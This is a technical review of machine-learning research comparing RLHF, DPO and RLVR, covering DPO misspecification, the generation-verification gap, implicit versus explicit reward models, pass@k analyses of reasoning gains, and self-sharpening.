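A model is misspecified if it cannot represent what it is supposed to learn, and more data doesn't fix that. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO picks the closest match to the true reward among the implicit rewards its generator can express. Which reward is closest depends on how often the judges compared each pair of answers. If the generator cannot express the true reward, changing those frequencies can change the result, even with unlimited data and judges who follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly.

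In their example, answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The generator has a single adjustable number, θ, and gives the three answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. Raising θ makes A more likely and B, the best answer, less likely. Suppose nearly all comparisons are between A and C. A usually wins, so DPO raises θ. With β = 10, θ ends up near 0.1 and the average reward falls from 2 to about 1.97. RLHF with an accurate reward model would instead lower θ, which would increase the average reward.

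Misspecification can also hurt RLHF. Shi and colleagues work out what happens with unlimited comparisons and exact optimization, depending on which model is at fault:

| Can the reward model express the true reward? | Can the generator express the optimal policy? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO both reach the optimum |
| Yes | No | RLHF finds the best available generator, and DPO may do worse |
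| No | Yes | DPO reaches the optimum, and RLHF may do worse |
| No | No | Either can win, but they tie if both models cover the same functions |

One example explains both middle rows. Let A and B be equally good answers and C a bad one. Suppose a model's score for C must always be halfway between its scores for A and B.

If the generator has this restriction, DPO can't fit the comparisons. They rank A and B equally and both above C, but moving A above C pushes B below C by the same amount. The best fit leaves all three equally likely (assuming the reference model does too), so the generator gives the bad answer, C, a third of the time. RLHF uses the true rewards, so it can make B less likely in order to make A more likely. If the penalty for moving away from the reference model is small enough, the generator can give A about 95% of the time and C about 5%.

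Now suppose only the reward model has the restriction. It gives all three answers the same score, so reinforcement learning has nothing to improve and returns the reference model, while DPO learns to avoid C.

Shi and colleagues prove with another example that DPO still falls short when only the generator is restricted, even if it samples new answers during training. When both models have the same restrictions, however, online DPO can beat both RLHF and ordinary DPO. Their online DPO gets new labels that reflect the judges' true preferences. Swamy and colleagues used a version that gets its labels from a reward model, so the result doesn't directly apply to it.

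Training real language models falls in the bottom row, where the theory gives no general ranking. There are far more possible answers than parameters, so no generator can represent every possible policy, and Gopalan and colleagues conclude that DPO is typically misspecified. The same reasoning applies to reward models.

Shi and colleagues argue that the generator is usually more limited than the reward model because it has to represent the Q-function. They note that developers sometimes get acceptable results with small reward models, but they also cite the well-known use of a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter generator as a sign that the reward model can be the less capable one. Network size doesn't show which model is further from its target.

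Their experiments confirm the middle rows under artificial conditions. RLHF beat online DPO when they froze half of a GPT-2 generator's layers, and online DPO won when they instead froze most of the reward model. In the first test, however, they gave RLHF the model that defined the true reward, so its reward model was perfect. The test doesn't show how often real reward models come close to that.

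Gopalan and colleagues added variables to DPO so that its fit is no longer limited to rewards the generator can express. In ordinary training, the modified method, AuxDPO, consistently matched held-out human preferences better than DPO did. This suggests that misspecification harms DPO in practice, although the added variables might also help for other reasons.

If proper learning is the reason for RLHF's advantage, the advantage should disappear with enough comparisons, because the data would eventually determine what the generator should do everywhere. If the cause is instead a misspecified generator, the advantage can persist with unlimited data, but a larger generator should reduce it.

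### Training with and without a verifier

*Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) compares imitation with learning from a checker's verdicts. The "verifier-free" learner gets n correct solutions from an expert, while the "verifier-based" learner gets n attempts by the base model (the model before this training) and a reward for each. These rewards add outside information, as in RLVR, so the theory doesn't address the comparison between RLHF and DPO.

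The reward measures both correctness and speed. A model gets no points until it reaches a correct solution, then one point for each token left in its budget. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, a model that solves the problem after 400 gets about 600 points.

The result needs two conditions on the base model:

- **Heterogeneity:** its solutions to the same problem vary a lot in how quickly they succeed.
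- **Anti-concentration:** it has a reasonable chance, c, of producing a solution that beats its own average by a certain margin.

Heterogeneity makes imitation hard because an expert that stays close to such a base model also produces a mixture of quick and slow solutions, and the imitator has no rewards to identify which ones are worth copying. Setlur and colleagues prove that every verifier-free method falls short of the expert in some case by at least about H/√n, where H is the token budget.

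Their verifier-based method trains a set of verifiers that fit the observed rewards, then chooses the generator that does best under the least favorable of them. It falls short of the best expert by at most about

(1/c) · H · log(number of candidate verifiers) / n.

If H and n are both 10,000, H/√n is 100 and H/n is 1. When the amount of data, n, grows in proportion to the budget, H, the advantage of the verifier-based method grows roughly as √H.

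Setlur and colleagues stress that they don't assume verification is easier to learn than generation. But their bound depends on the number of candidate verifiers, which must include the true reward. A verifier must therefore be learnable from the available data, though they never compare how hard this is with how hard it is to learn a generator. Their result for imitation is a worst case, so SFT can still do well on many tasks.

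They checked both conditions on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, using MATH, a set of competition problems. The models' solutions varied considerably. About a quarter of the correct ones beat the average by the required margin, on easy and hard problems alike. That estimate counts only correct solutions, so c is about a quarter of the model's success rate. For a problem the model solves half the time, c is about 0.125. For one it solves once in 1,000 attempts, c is about 0.00025, and the guarantee is 500 times weaker. Real models therefore meet the condition well on problems they sometimes solve, but barely meet it on the hardest ones.

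On MATH, Setlur and colleagues compared SFT with best-of-N sampling, using a trained verifier, in place of full reinforcement learning. The SFT model learned from solutions they built by joining several wrong attempts to a correct one. With the same amount of training data, best-of-N needed about an eighth as many tokens at test time to match SFT's accuracy. As the theory predicts, the advantage depended on heterogeneity. Best-of-N was 4.7 percentage points more accurate than SFT on the problems with the most varied solutions, but 2.1 points less accurate on those with the least varied.

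## Controlled experiments on summarization that remove the gap

The theorem that RLHF and DPO end at the same generator assumes that both methods search the same set of functions and find the best fit exactly. Swamy and colleagues designed an experiment to match those assumptions as closely as they could, and online training still performed better. They then changed the task in ways meant to make checking an answer as hard as producing one. If their explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage on these versions of the task.

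### The main comparison

The models write short summaries of Reddit posts. A public dataset from OpenAI has about 117,000 posts with human-written summaries, and about 93,000 comparisons in which people chose between two summaries of the same post. The generators are openly available Pythia models with 1.4 or 2.8 billion parameters. Swamy and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on the human-written summaries, and every later run starts from the resulting SFT model.

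Offline DPO trains the SFT model directly on the human comparisons. The online version has more steps:

1. A copy of the SFT model learns from the same comparisons and becomes the explicit reward model.
2. The generator writes 25 summaries of each post.
3. The reward model ranks the 25, and the top and bottom ones form a new pair.
4. DPO trains the generator on the new pairs.

Using DPO in both cases rules out differences between training algorithms as an explanation for the results. The size of the reward model's scores cannot explain them either, because DPO uses only which summary in a pair ranks higher. "Online" here means that the generator produces one fresh batch of summaries before this training starts, rather than new ones throughout training.

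To evaluate a model, GPT-4o compares its summaries of 600 posts with the human-written ones. The win rate is the share of posts for which GPT-4o prefers the model's summary. These are the results over three training runs with different random seeds:

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO, one pass | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | – |
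| Online DPO, starting from the SFT model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online DPO from the SFT model beats one offline pass by about 6 points at both model sizes, with the same number of training steps. Online training also improves a model already trained with offline DPO. For the smaller model, a second offline pass adds 2.5 points, while an online round adds 9.6 without any new human judgments. For the larger model, the online round adds 4.5 points, which leaves it slightly behind the model trained online directly from SFT.

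An earlier version of the paper has two further checks. Swamy and colleagues tuned offline DPO until it scored well above the results in previous work, so they weren't comparing online training with a weak baseline. They also evaluated the models without GPT-4o, by measuring how well each one fitted the preference data while staying close to the reference model. Online training also did better on that measure, so it probably didn't win just by exploiting quirks in GPT-4o's judgments.

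Swamy and colleagues emphasize that only the training data differs between the offline and online runs, but that data differs in several ways at once. The offline pairs contain summaries written by a variety of other models, and people labeled the pairs. Each online pair contains the best and worst of 25 summaries from the generator itself, as ranked by the reward model. It would have been useful to include a control run trained on the offline pairs relabeled by the reward model, and another trained on fresh summaries ranked by DPO's implicit reward model. Without these controls, it's hard to separate the benefit of an explicit verifier from the benefit of fresh samples.

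The runs probably also differ slightly in the training itself, not only in their data. The generator writes its 25 summaries at a temperature of 0.1, so it chooses its most likely tokens almost every time. To match this, Swamy and colleagues multiply the model's raw outputs by 10 before turning them into probabilities, but they describe this step only for online training. It makes the DPO score more sensitive to small changes in the generator, though nobody has shown that this affects the win rate.

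### Five rival explanations

Tang and colleagues concluded in 2024 that feedback on a model's own answers is valuable in itself. Swamy and colleagues object that, by the data-processing inequality, fresh summaries add no information about what people prefer. With enough computation, one could find the best generator for a given reward model without sampling anything.

That is correct, but the inequality applies equally to training a reward model, which did help. If a reward model can help because data and computation are limited, fresh samples may help for the same reason. One of the paper's own results suggests this. Selecting among a DPO model's summaries with its own implicit reward improved the win rate without a separate verifier, though selecting with explicit reward models worked better.

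A second possible cause is that offline training regularizes too weakly to keep the generator close to the reference model. Song and colleagues proved in 2024 that offline methods need comparisons covering everything the generator might write, because they have no other way to control drift. Swamy and colleagues accept that this is "certainly a contributing factor" but doubt that it explains the whole difference. In earlier work, adding an explicit penalty for drift to DPO narrowed the difference without closing it. SimPO performs well on several benchmarks without a reference model. Online methods also outperform offline ones on some tasks where staying close to the reference hardly matters.

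They add that their offline and online runs use the same penalty. This argument is weak because Song and colleagues argue that the same formula restrains a generator less when the data doesn't include the generator's own answers. The runs that start from the offline DPO model also use that model as their reference, so they can move further from the SFT model than the purely offline runs.

Online training might also be an easier optimization problem. Xu and colleagues argued in 2024 that offline training has more poor solutions to get stuck in, but they compared DPO with a different online algorithm. Here both methods use the same algorithm, and it is unclear why an equal number of fresh examples would make it work better. Swamy and colleagues therefore considered a subtler version of this explanation, in which redundant data reduces the computation needed to find a solution, just as extra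 digits make a sudoku easier even if the original clues already determine the answer.

If redundancy were the cause, more of it should help. In a test of this, the generator also wrote summaries for the posts in the SFT dataset and the reward model ranked them, which nearly tripled the training data. The win rate rose from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one. With 600 test posts, a single win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so these gains are too small to distinguish from zero. Adding posts therefore helps little once the generator has tens of thousands of fresh pairs, but the original batch may still have been easier to learn from than the human comparisons.

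The fourth explanation is that reward models make better use of varied data. The human comparisons include summaries from many models, so Swamy and colleagues built a narrower dataset to see whether the advantage would shrink. The 1.4-billion-parameter SFT model wrote two summaries of each post, and GPT-4o picked the better one. Offline DPO on these pairs reached 56.8%, online DPO from the SFT model reached 58.8%, and online DPO from the offline DPO model reached 65.2%.

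Swamy and colleagues focus on the 8.4-point rise from 56.8% to 65.2% and conclude that the variety of the data isn't the cause. But the model at 65.2% had twice as much training, and this experiment has no run with two offline passes for comparison. With equal training, the advantage of online training is only 2.0 points, down from 6.4 with the human comparisons. They consider this unsurprising, since online training from the SFT model now amounts to relabeling the same model's summaries with a reward model instead of GPT-4o.

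This result fits poorly with their own explanation. If reward models help because a simple verifier is easier to learn, they should help no matter who wrote the summaries. Instead, most of their advantage under equal training disappeared once the offline pairs came from the model being trained, as one would expect if a model's own samples are valuable in themselves. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the labels also came from GPT-4o instead of people, and the differences are not much larger than the noise.

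The last rival explanation is that explicit reward models generalize better than implicit ones. Swamy and colleagues trained an explicit reward model, a DPO model, and an implicit reward model without a reference model. They then measured how much probability each gave to people's actual choices in held-out comparisons, where guessing would give 0.5:

| Reward model | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
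|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 0.593 | 0.610 |
| Implicit, no reference model | 0.567 | 0.598 |
| Implicit, from DPO | 0.526 | 0.545 |

Swamy and colleagues also used each reward model for best-of-N sampling, with up to 25 summaries sampled from either the SFT or the DPO generator. At the larger values of N, the win rates followed the same order. They therefore don't reject this explanation, but they consider it incomplete. It doesn't explain why an explicit model already does better on comparisons like those in its training data, when all three start from the same model and are trained on the same examples. They argue that an implicit reward model has to learn something as complicated as a generator.

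A more mundane possible explanation is the difference in training settings. The explicit reward model used a learning rate ten times as high as the implicit ones and batches half the size, so it made twice as many updates in one pass through the data. Swamy and colleagues chose the low learning rate because it gave much better results for DPO, but the rate that produces the best generator may not produce the best reward model. The probabilities in the table also reflect confidence, so a DPO model can rank most pairs correctly while giving probabilities close to 0.5. Best-of-N avoids this problem because it uses only the ranking, but it doesn't remove the difference in learning rates.

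Swamy and colleagues argue that their hypothesis fits all these results because none of the changes made producing a summary easier relative to checking one. The hypothesis therefore predicts roughly the same outcome each time, so a tougher test needs a task where it predicts a different one.

### Two-word summaries

One way to remove the gap is to simplify the generator's task. If every answer were a single token, the generator would have no continuations to sum over, so it should be no harder to learn than the reward. Swamy and colleagues approximated this case with two-word summaries, which they limited to 5 tokens instead of the usual limit of 53.

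No human comparisons exist for two-word summaries, so GPT-4o wrote pairs of them, picked the winners, supplied the reference summaries and judged the results. The 1.4-billion-parameter SFT model had a win rate of 6.3%. Offline DPO raised it to 21.9%, and a round of online DPO then raised it to 23.2%, a gain of 1.3 points compared with 9.6 for the same model on ordinary summaries. The evaluation used 6,000 posts, ten times the usual number, so noise is unlikely to have hidden a large gain.

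The result matched the prediction, but other factors could also explain it. Two-word summaries leave less room to improve, because a good one and a mediocre one may differ by a single word. The generator's 25 attempts at a temperature of 0.1 probably include many duplicates, and DPO learns little from a pair of nearly identical summaries. Better summaries clearly existed, since GPT-4o preferred its own more than three times in four, but the reward model can only choose among summaries that the small Pythia model writes.

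The reward model's training data may also have been a poor match for the summaries it later ranked. GPT-4o wrote both summaries in each training pair, but the reward model then ranked weaker summaries from a Pythia model. In the narrow-data experiment, by contrast, the SFT model wrote the summaries used to train the reward model.

Some rival explanations also predict a smaller advantage here. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than ordinary ones, so a fixed number of comparisons covers more of what the generator might write. Offline training should therefore do relatively better on short answers if poor coverage is what holds it back. This means the result does little to distinguish the proper-learning hypothesis from Song and colleagues' coverage argument.

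The gap may also still exist for two-word summaries. Swamy and colleagues inferred from the structure of the task that these summaries have little or no gap, but didn't measure it. Shi and colleagues proved that learning a reward first can take much less data than DPO on an artificial task whose answers have only two tokens. A short answer makes the generator's job simpler, but how much simpler depends on the reward.

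By the same reasoning, online training should have a larger advantage on longer tasks, such as conversations with many turns, work by AI agents, and robotics. Swamy and colleagues leave this for future work. A larger advantage there would also fit the coverage argument, since longer answers are harder to cover.

### A reward that depends on a hidden text

The other way to remove the gap is to make verification harder. Swamy and colleagues did this by replacing preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of how closely a summary's wording matches a human-written reference. The score is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with other words allowed in between. If the reference is "my dog ate my homework" and the summary is "the dog ate homework", the longest shared sequence is "dog ate homework", which makes up three of the summary's four words and three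 of the reference's five. ROUGE-L combines these two fractions into a score of about 0.67.

Neither the generator nor the reward model has access to the reference text. Swamy and colleagues reason that a perfect verifier would need a table listing the reference summary for every post. Anyone with that table could produce a perfect summary by copying the post's entry, so checking and producing should be about equally complex.

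The 1.4-billion-parameter SFT model wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the ones with the highest and lowest ROUGE-L scores became the preference pairs. Offline DPO reached an average score of 0.354 on new posts. A round of online DPO with a learned reward model left it at 0.352, while a second offline pass gave 0.358. The small gain from the second pass suggests that the first had not reached the model's limit.

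The narrow-data experiment is the closest comparison. It also used summaries written by the SFT model, an automatic method for picking the winners, and a round of online training after offline DPO. The online round added 8.4 points of win rate when the target was GPT-4o's preference, but nothing when the target was ROUGE-L. Fresh samples and extra training evidently help with only some criteria, which counts against the simplest version of the view that a model's own samples are valuable in themselves.

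But nobody can know the exact wording of the hidden reference for a new post, so the reward model can learn only what references tend to have in common, such as their typical length and vocabulary. Its rankings may therefore be bad, and training against a bad verifier should fail under any explanation of why good verifiers help. Swamy and colleagues don't report how accurately this reward model ranked summaries of new posts. If it was close to guessing, the experiment removed the usable verifier rather than making checking and producing equally hard.

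A more informative test would use a criterion that a reward model can learn accurately but that is no simpler than the best generator for it. If online training still added nothing, that would be much stronger evidence for the proper-learning hypothesis. The ROUGE-L result supports the weaker claim that online training helps only when the reward model has learned something useful.

### How large a reward model needs to be

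Both tests rely on the assumption that ordinary summaries have a gap. To support this, Swamy and colleagues trained reward models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and used each for best-of-N sampling, with up to 25 summaries from a generator of 1.4 or 6.9 billion parameters. The size of the reward model made almost no difference. The smallest reward model chose among the larger generator's summaries about as well as the largest one did, and the largest one gave no clear benefit with the smaller generator. Larger generators, however, wrote better summaries. Swamy and colleagues conclude that approximating the reward takes a smaller network than approximating a good generator.

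This is the most direct evidence in the paper that judging summaries is simpler than writing them, but the test varies the number of parameters, while the hypothesis is about how many comparisons each model needs. A small network can represent functions that take many examples to learn. For example, the sudoku checker from earlier is a short program, but a model trained only on correct and incorrect grids might need many of them to learn the rules.

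The flat results could also have other causes. All the reward models learned from the same human comparisons, and if those are too few or too inconsistent, extra parameters won't help. The 25 summaries were again sampled at a temperature of 0.1, so they may have been too similar for a better reward model to pick a noticeably better one. Pretraining also gives larger generators more knowledge of language, which could improve their summaries even if the best generator for this task is simple. A more direct test would measure how many comparisons reward models and generators of various sizes need to reach a given quality.

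### Less preference data

In the earlier version of the paper, Swamy and colleagues did vary the number of comparisons. They trained offline DPO, and online DPO from the SFT model, on smaller and smaller fractions of the preference data. Online DPO kept a roughly constant lead of 10 to 12 points in win rate. The version they submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, omits this experiment, and its main comparison from the same starting point shows a difference of only about 6 points.

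The proper-learning hypothesis predicts that this lead will vanish with enough comparisons. Swamy and colleagues suggest that the available data falls far short of that amount. They also propose that the reward model grows more complicated as it trains on more comparisons but always stays simpler than the generator that scores best under it, which would keep the lead steady.

That is possible, but a cause unrelated to the amount of data would more naturally produce a steady advantage. If online training wins because the generator learns from its own summaries, for example, there is no obvious reason for its lead to depend on how many human comparisons the reward model was trained on. A misspecified generator could also produce a steady lead. Shi and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments look more like a data advantage, since the lead of explicit reward models over implicit ones grew as comparisons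 became scarcer. But those experiments compared the reward models, not the generators trained with them.

Swamy and colleagues state in the abstract of the 2026 ICLR version that the two-stage route requires less data than offline training. A constant lead supports this in one sense, because if more comparisons raise the win rate of both methods, the method with the lead needs fewer of them to reach any given win rate. But this would be true whatever caused the lead, so it isn't evidence that the verifier was easier to learn. This kind of experiment could refute the hypothesis only if we knew in advance how much data is enough for the advantage to shrink, and Swamy and colleagues don't estimate this.

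## Experiments that point to other causes

In the summarization experiments, explicit reward models judged answers better than implicit ones. Swamy and colleagues argued that implicit reward models do worse because they must learn something as complicated as a generator. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, also find that implicit reward models often do worse, but dispute this explanation.

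Explicit and implicit reward models can start from the same language model and fit the same comparisons. An explicit one computes its score from the network's hidden representation of the whole answer, a list of numbers inside the network. But raising an answer's implicit score also makes the model more likely to write that answer, and it seems natural that this would be difficult when correct answers are hard to produce.

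### Ranking answers without being able to produce them

Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can rank answers perfectly and still be a very poor generator. Their Theorem 1 calls a reward model a verifier with margin δ if it scores every correct answer at least δ higher than every incorrect one. An implicit reward model can do this even if

P(correct) ≤ P_ref(correct) · e^(δ/β),

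where P(correct) is the total probability the generator gives to correct answers, and P_ref(correct) is the same total for the reference model.

The proof constructs such a generator by multiplying the reference model's probability for each correct answer by e^(δ/β), then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1. Each correct answer then scores exactly δ more than each incorrect one. Suppose β is 0.1, δ is 0.5, and the reference model gives a correct answer once in a billion attempts. The factor is e^5, or about 148. The new model ranks every pair correctly but gives a correct answer only about once in seven million attempts.

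The theorem shows only that such a model exists, so Razin and colleagues also tested whether training would produce one, using Hamiltonian cycles. They started from a Pythia model with about 1 billion parameters. Each of the 1,000 training prompts described a map of ten towns with at least one valid tour. The preferred answer listed the towns in a valid order, and the rejected answer listed them in an invalid one. On 200 new maps, the implicit reward model ranked 99.3% of the pairs correctly, and the explicit one 98.0%. When the implicit model made one attempt per map to write a tour itself, it never succeeded, even on the maps it had trained on.

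The experiment's few thousand attempts were probably too few to detect even a tenfold improvement over random guessing, because a random ordering of ten towns has a 1 in 181,440 chance of matching a particular tour. The ranking task may also have been too easy. Roads join about 38% of the pairs of towns on an average map, so if the rejected orders were random, only about four of their ten steps followed a road, compared with all ten in a tour. A rough count of the roads would be enough to tell them apart. Rejected answers with a single missing road would have been a better test.

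Still, the example suggests how a model could rank answers well without being able to produce good ones. It could learn to favor any unvisited town that has a road from the current one. This rule needs no planning and ranks tours above orders with missing roads, but following it often leads to a dead end. The exact implicit reward also reflects how likely each step is to lead to a complete tour, but a model evidently doesn't have to learn all of that to rank answers well.

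### Surface wording

Razin and colleagues' explanation is that implicit reward models rely more on the particular words in an answer. When training raises the score an explicit reward model gives an answer, it also raises the scores of answers with similar hidden representations, which tend to have similar meanings. Training an implicit reward model instead changes the probabilities of particular tokens. Since the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, making "yes" more likely leaves less probability for "certainly". Raising the score of one answer can therefore lower the score of its paraphrase.

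They prove this for an extreme case with one-token answers and fixed hidden representations. Each token has its own output weights, and training never changes the weights of answers that don't appear in the data. The implicit model's accuracy on pairs of new answers therefore stays at exactly 50%. An explicit model can rank new answers correctly if the hidden representations separate good answers from bad ones.

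In a small experiment with four language models, explicit and implicit reward models both learned to rank answers that agreed with a statement, such as "A truthful reply is yes", above answers that disagreed, and they made no mistakes on these answers. On paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit models were still always right, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. This is far worse than guessing, as one would expect if learning one wording lowers the score of another.

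For a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues trained reward models from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset of chat answers. GPT-4.1 then paraphrased or translated the test answers. They also tested the models on mathematics and code. These are the average accuracies:

| Test set | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, original wording | 75.2% | 64.6% |
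| Chat, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| Chat, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| Chat, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| Mathematics (RewardBench) | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| Code (RewardBench) | 75.4% | 83.0% |

Unlike the summarization experiments, this comparison used the same learning rate for both kinds of reward model, and both fitted their training data almost perfectly. Different training settings therefore don't explain the explicit models' lead on chat. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of diverse preferences, shows a similar difference. An implicit reward model from Tülu 3 averaged 55.4%, and an explicit one averaged 64.7%. Both were built on Llama 3.1 8B, but they learned from different data.

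Correct answers are hard to produce in mathematics and code, yet the implicit reward models did as well as the explicit ones or better in both. This counts against the idea that learning to generate makes a reward model a worse judge.

But the table only partly supports the surface-wording explanation. Translation changes nearly every word, so if that explanation were right, it should hurt the implicit models most. They lost about 3 points, while the explicit models lost 9 to 11, which cut the explicit models' lead from 10.6 points to 2.9 in French and 5.0 in Spanish. Perhaps the hidden representations are less useful in those languages.

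Better support comes from explicit and implicit reward models trained on RewardMATH. Both kinds got about 97% right on new examples from the same dataset, but on the mathematics problems from RewardBench, the explicit models got 98.8% right and the implicit ones only 51.5%.

### What this leaves of the gap explanation

Razin and colleagues present evidence against one explanation of why implicit reward models rank answers poorly. They accept that a generation-verification gap may still explain why RLHF produces better generators than DPO. In their experiment, training on comparisons produced a model that recognizes tours but cannot write one. Getting a tour from it would still require searching for answers that score well, which RLHF's third step does by training the generator against a verifier.

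The proof shows how much this step could add. Its generator is exactly the soft-optimal policy for a verifier that gives δ points to correct answers and none to incorrect ones. In the example above, e^(δ/β) was too small to make correct answers common. If δ/β were 30 instead of 5, the factor would be about 10^13, and the soft-optimal policy would almost always be right. In practice, reinforcement learning would have difficulty reaching that policy, because it has to sample a correct answer before it can reinforce one. A verifier that also gave credit for partial tours would help.

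The surface-wording account could also explain RLHF's lead without a gap in difficulty between checking and producing answers. If an explicit reward model learns more about meaning from the same comparisons, a generator trained against it should improve even on tasks where checking is no easier. Researchers could test this by running online training with explicit and implicit reward models that rank answers equally well. If the explicit models lost their advantage, better ranking would be enough to explain it.

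### Concentrating on answers the model already gives

Other researchers question how much reinforcement learning teaches a model, even with a perfect verifier. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that RLVR mostly makes a model more likely to give correct answers it could already give.

They measure this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If RLVR taught new solutions, the trained model should solve more problems than the base model even when both get many attempts.

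In mathematics, code and visual reasoning, trained models did better when k was small, but base models generally caught up and overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at k = 128. Yue and colleagues also followed a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as it trained with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems:

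| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The loss at k = 256 is small at first. In a comparison of six training algorithms, pass@256 on the new problems ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, so some trained models matched or slightly beat the base model.

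The trained models also solved mostly the same problems as the base models. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, a base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all of which were among the 23. The base model's correct answers don't seem to be lucky guesses, because when Yue and colleagues read its solutions to the hardest problems it had solved, they found sound reasoning for five of the six they could judge clearly. Training on solutions written by a stronger model, by contrast, raised pass@k at every k they tested.

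Training with the verifier can still teach a model which of its existing approaches work, information the base model lacked or could not use. Pass@256 assumes an answer key that identifies the correct answer among the base model's 256 samples, whereas the trained model's 28.3% on new problems requires no key.

How much information a pass-or-fail verdict provides depends on how often the model succeeds. On average, a verdict provides one bit if both outcomes are equally likely, about 0.08 bits if 1% of answers pass, and none if every answer fails. Such a verifier therefore provides little information about solutions that the model almost never tries.

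### Longer and broader training

Yue and colleagues leave open whether RLVR on a larger scale could take a model beyond its base. More steps on the same problems didn't do so in their GRPO run. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on new ones, while pass@256 on new problems fell by more than 4.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that such losses can hide real gains. Its experiments tracked individual problems during training. The model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed in 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others, so the total number of solvable problems fell. Training on only the hardest problems raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. *The Invisible Leash?* (2025) also counts gains and losses for each question,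 and finds more losses than gains across the models it evaluates.

According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), the problems most at risk are those the base model solves only occasionally. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and GRPO samples eight answers, the group has only about an 8% chance of containing a correct one. Most groups therefore have no correct answer to reinforce, while updates from other problems can make the rare solution even rarer. The paper proposes keeping the model close to its base on such problems and sharpening only where correct answers are already common enough.

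Failing 256 times doesn't prove that a model cannot solve a problem, since a model with a 0.1% success rate would fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time. Some newly solvable problems may therefore have had rare solutions all along. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) makes a stronger claim about models that read images. It reports that the base model had effectively no valid solutions to its spatial tasks at any sampling budget, while the trained model succeeded and also did better on other map-reading tasks. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) tries to reconcile the findings with a two-stage account of training, in which the range of problems a model can solve may shrink or expand.

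Fine-tuning can produce new solutions because the model's samples change as it learns. Success on easier problems can make useful steps more common, and the model may then combine those steps to solve problems that the base model almost never solved. Each verdict adds little information, but by learning from many verdicts the model can reach a solution that no single sample from the base model contained.

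### Sharpening without outside feedback

A model can also improve without an outside verifier. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) studies models that score their own answers, for example by the total probability they give to each one. Training a model to favor the answers it scores highest is called sharpening. Sharpening cannot add information, by the data-processing inequality, so any improvement must come from better use of what the model already contains.

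This can work because a model can easily compute the probability of a finished answer, while finding its most probable answer can be very hard. Suppose it starts an answer with X 60% of the time and Y 40% of the time, and that X has ten equally likely endings while Y has only one. Choosing the most likely token at each step produces an answer that starts with X and has a probability of 6%, even though the answer that starts with Y has a probability of 40%. For long answers, finding the most probable one is NP-hard in the worst case.

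One sharpening method is rejection sampling with the model as its own verifier. Developers sample N answers to each prompt from the model, then fine-tune it on the answer to which it assigns the highest probability.

Huang and colleagues prove that the number of samples this requires grows with the average of 1/P over prompts, where P is the probability of the model's most likely answer. The average is 100 if P is 1% for every prompt, and a million if P is one in a million. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can avoid this dependence, but only if the set of possible models has a favorable structure.

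In experiments with seven models and six tasks, picking the most probable of 50 answers often gave higher accuracy than choosing the most likely token at each step. Fine-tuning on the selected answers also improved several of the models. This is evidence that, within a single model, checking an answer can take less computation than producing a good one. It helps explain how RLHF can improve a generator even when the reward model contains no information beyond the original comparisons.

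Sharpening helps only if a model's most probable answers tend to be correct. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. With its own log-probabilities as the reward and β = 0.1, reinforcement learning raises these probabilities to the eleventh power and rescales them, which gives about 92%, 4% and 4%. Accuracy rises from 40% to about 92% if the first answer is right, but falls from 30% to about 4% if one of the others is. Across many problems, this could raise pass@1 and lower pass@k, as Yue and colleagues found with an outside verifier.

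### Random rewards

If RLVR partly works by sharpening, some of its gains might not need a correct verifier. Shao and colleagues tested this in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) by training models with random rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on the newer AIME 2025 problems.

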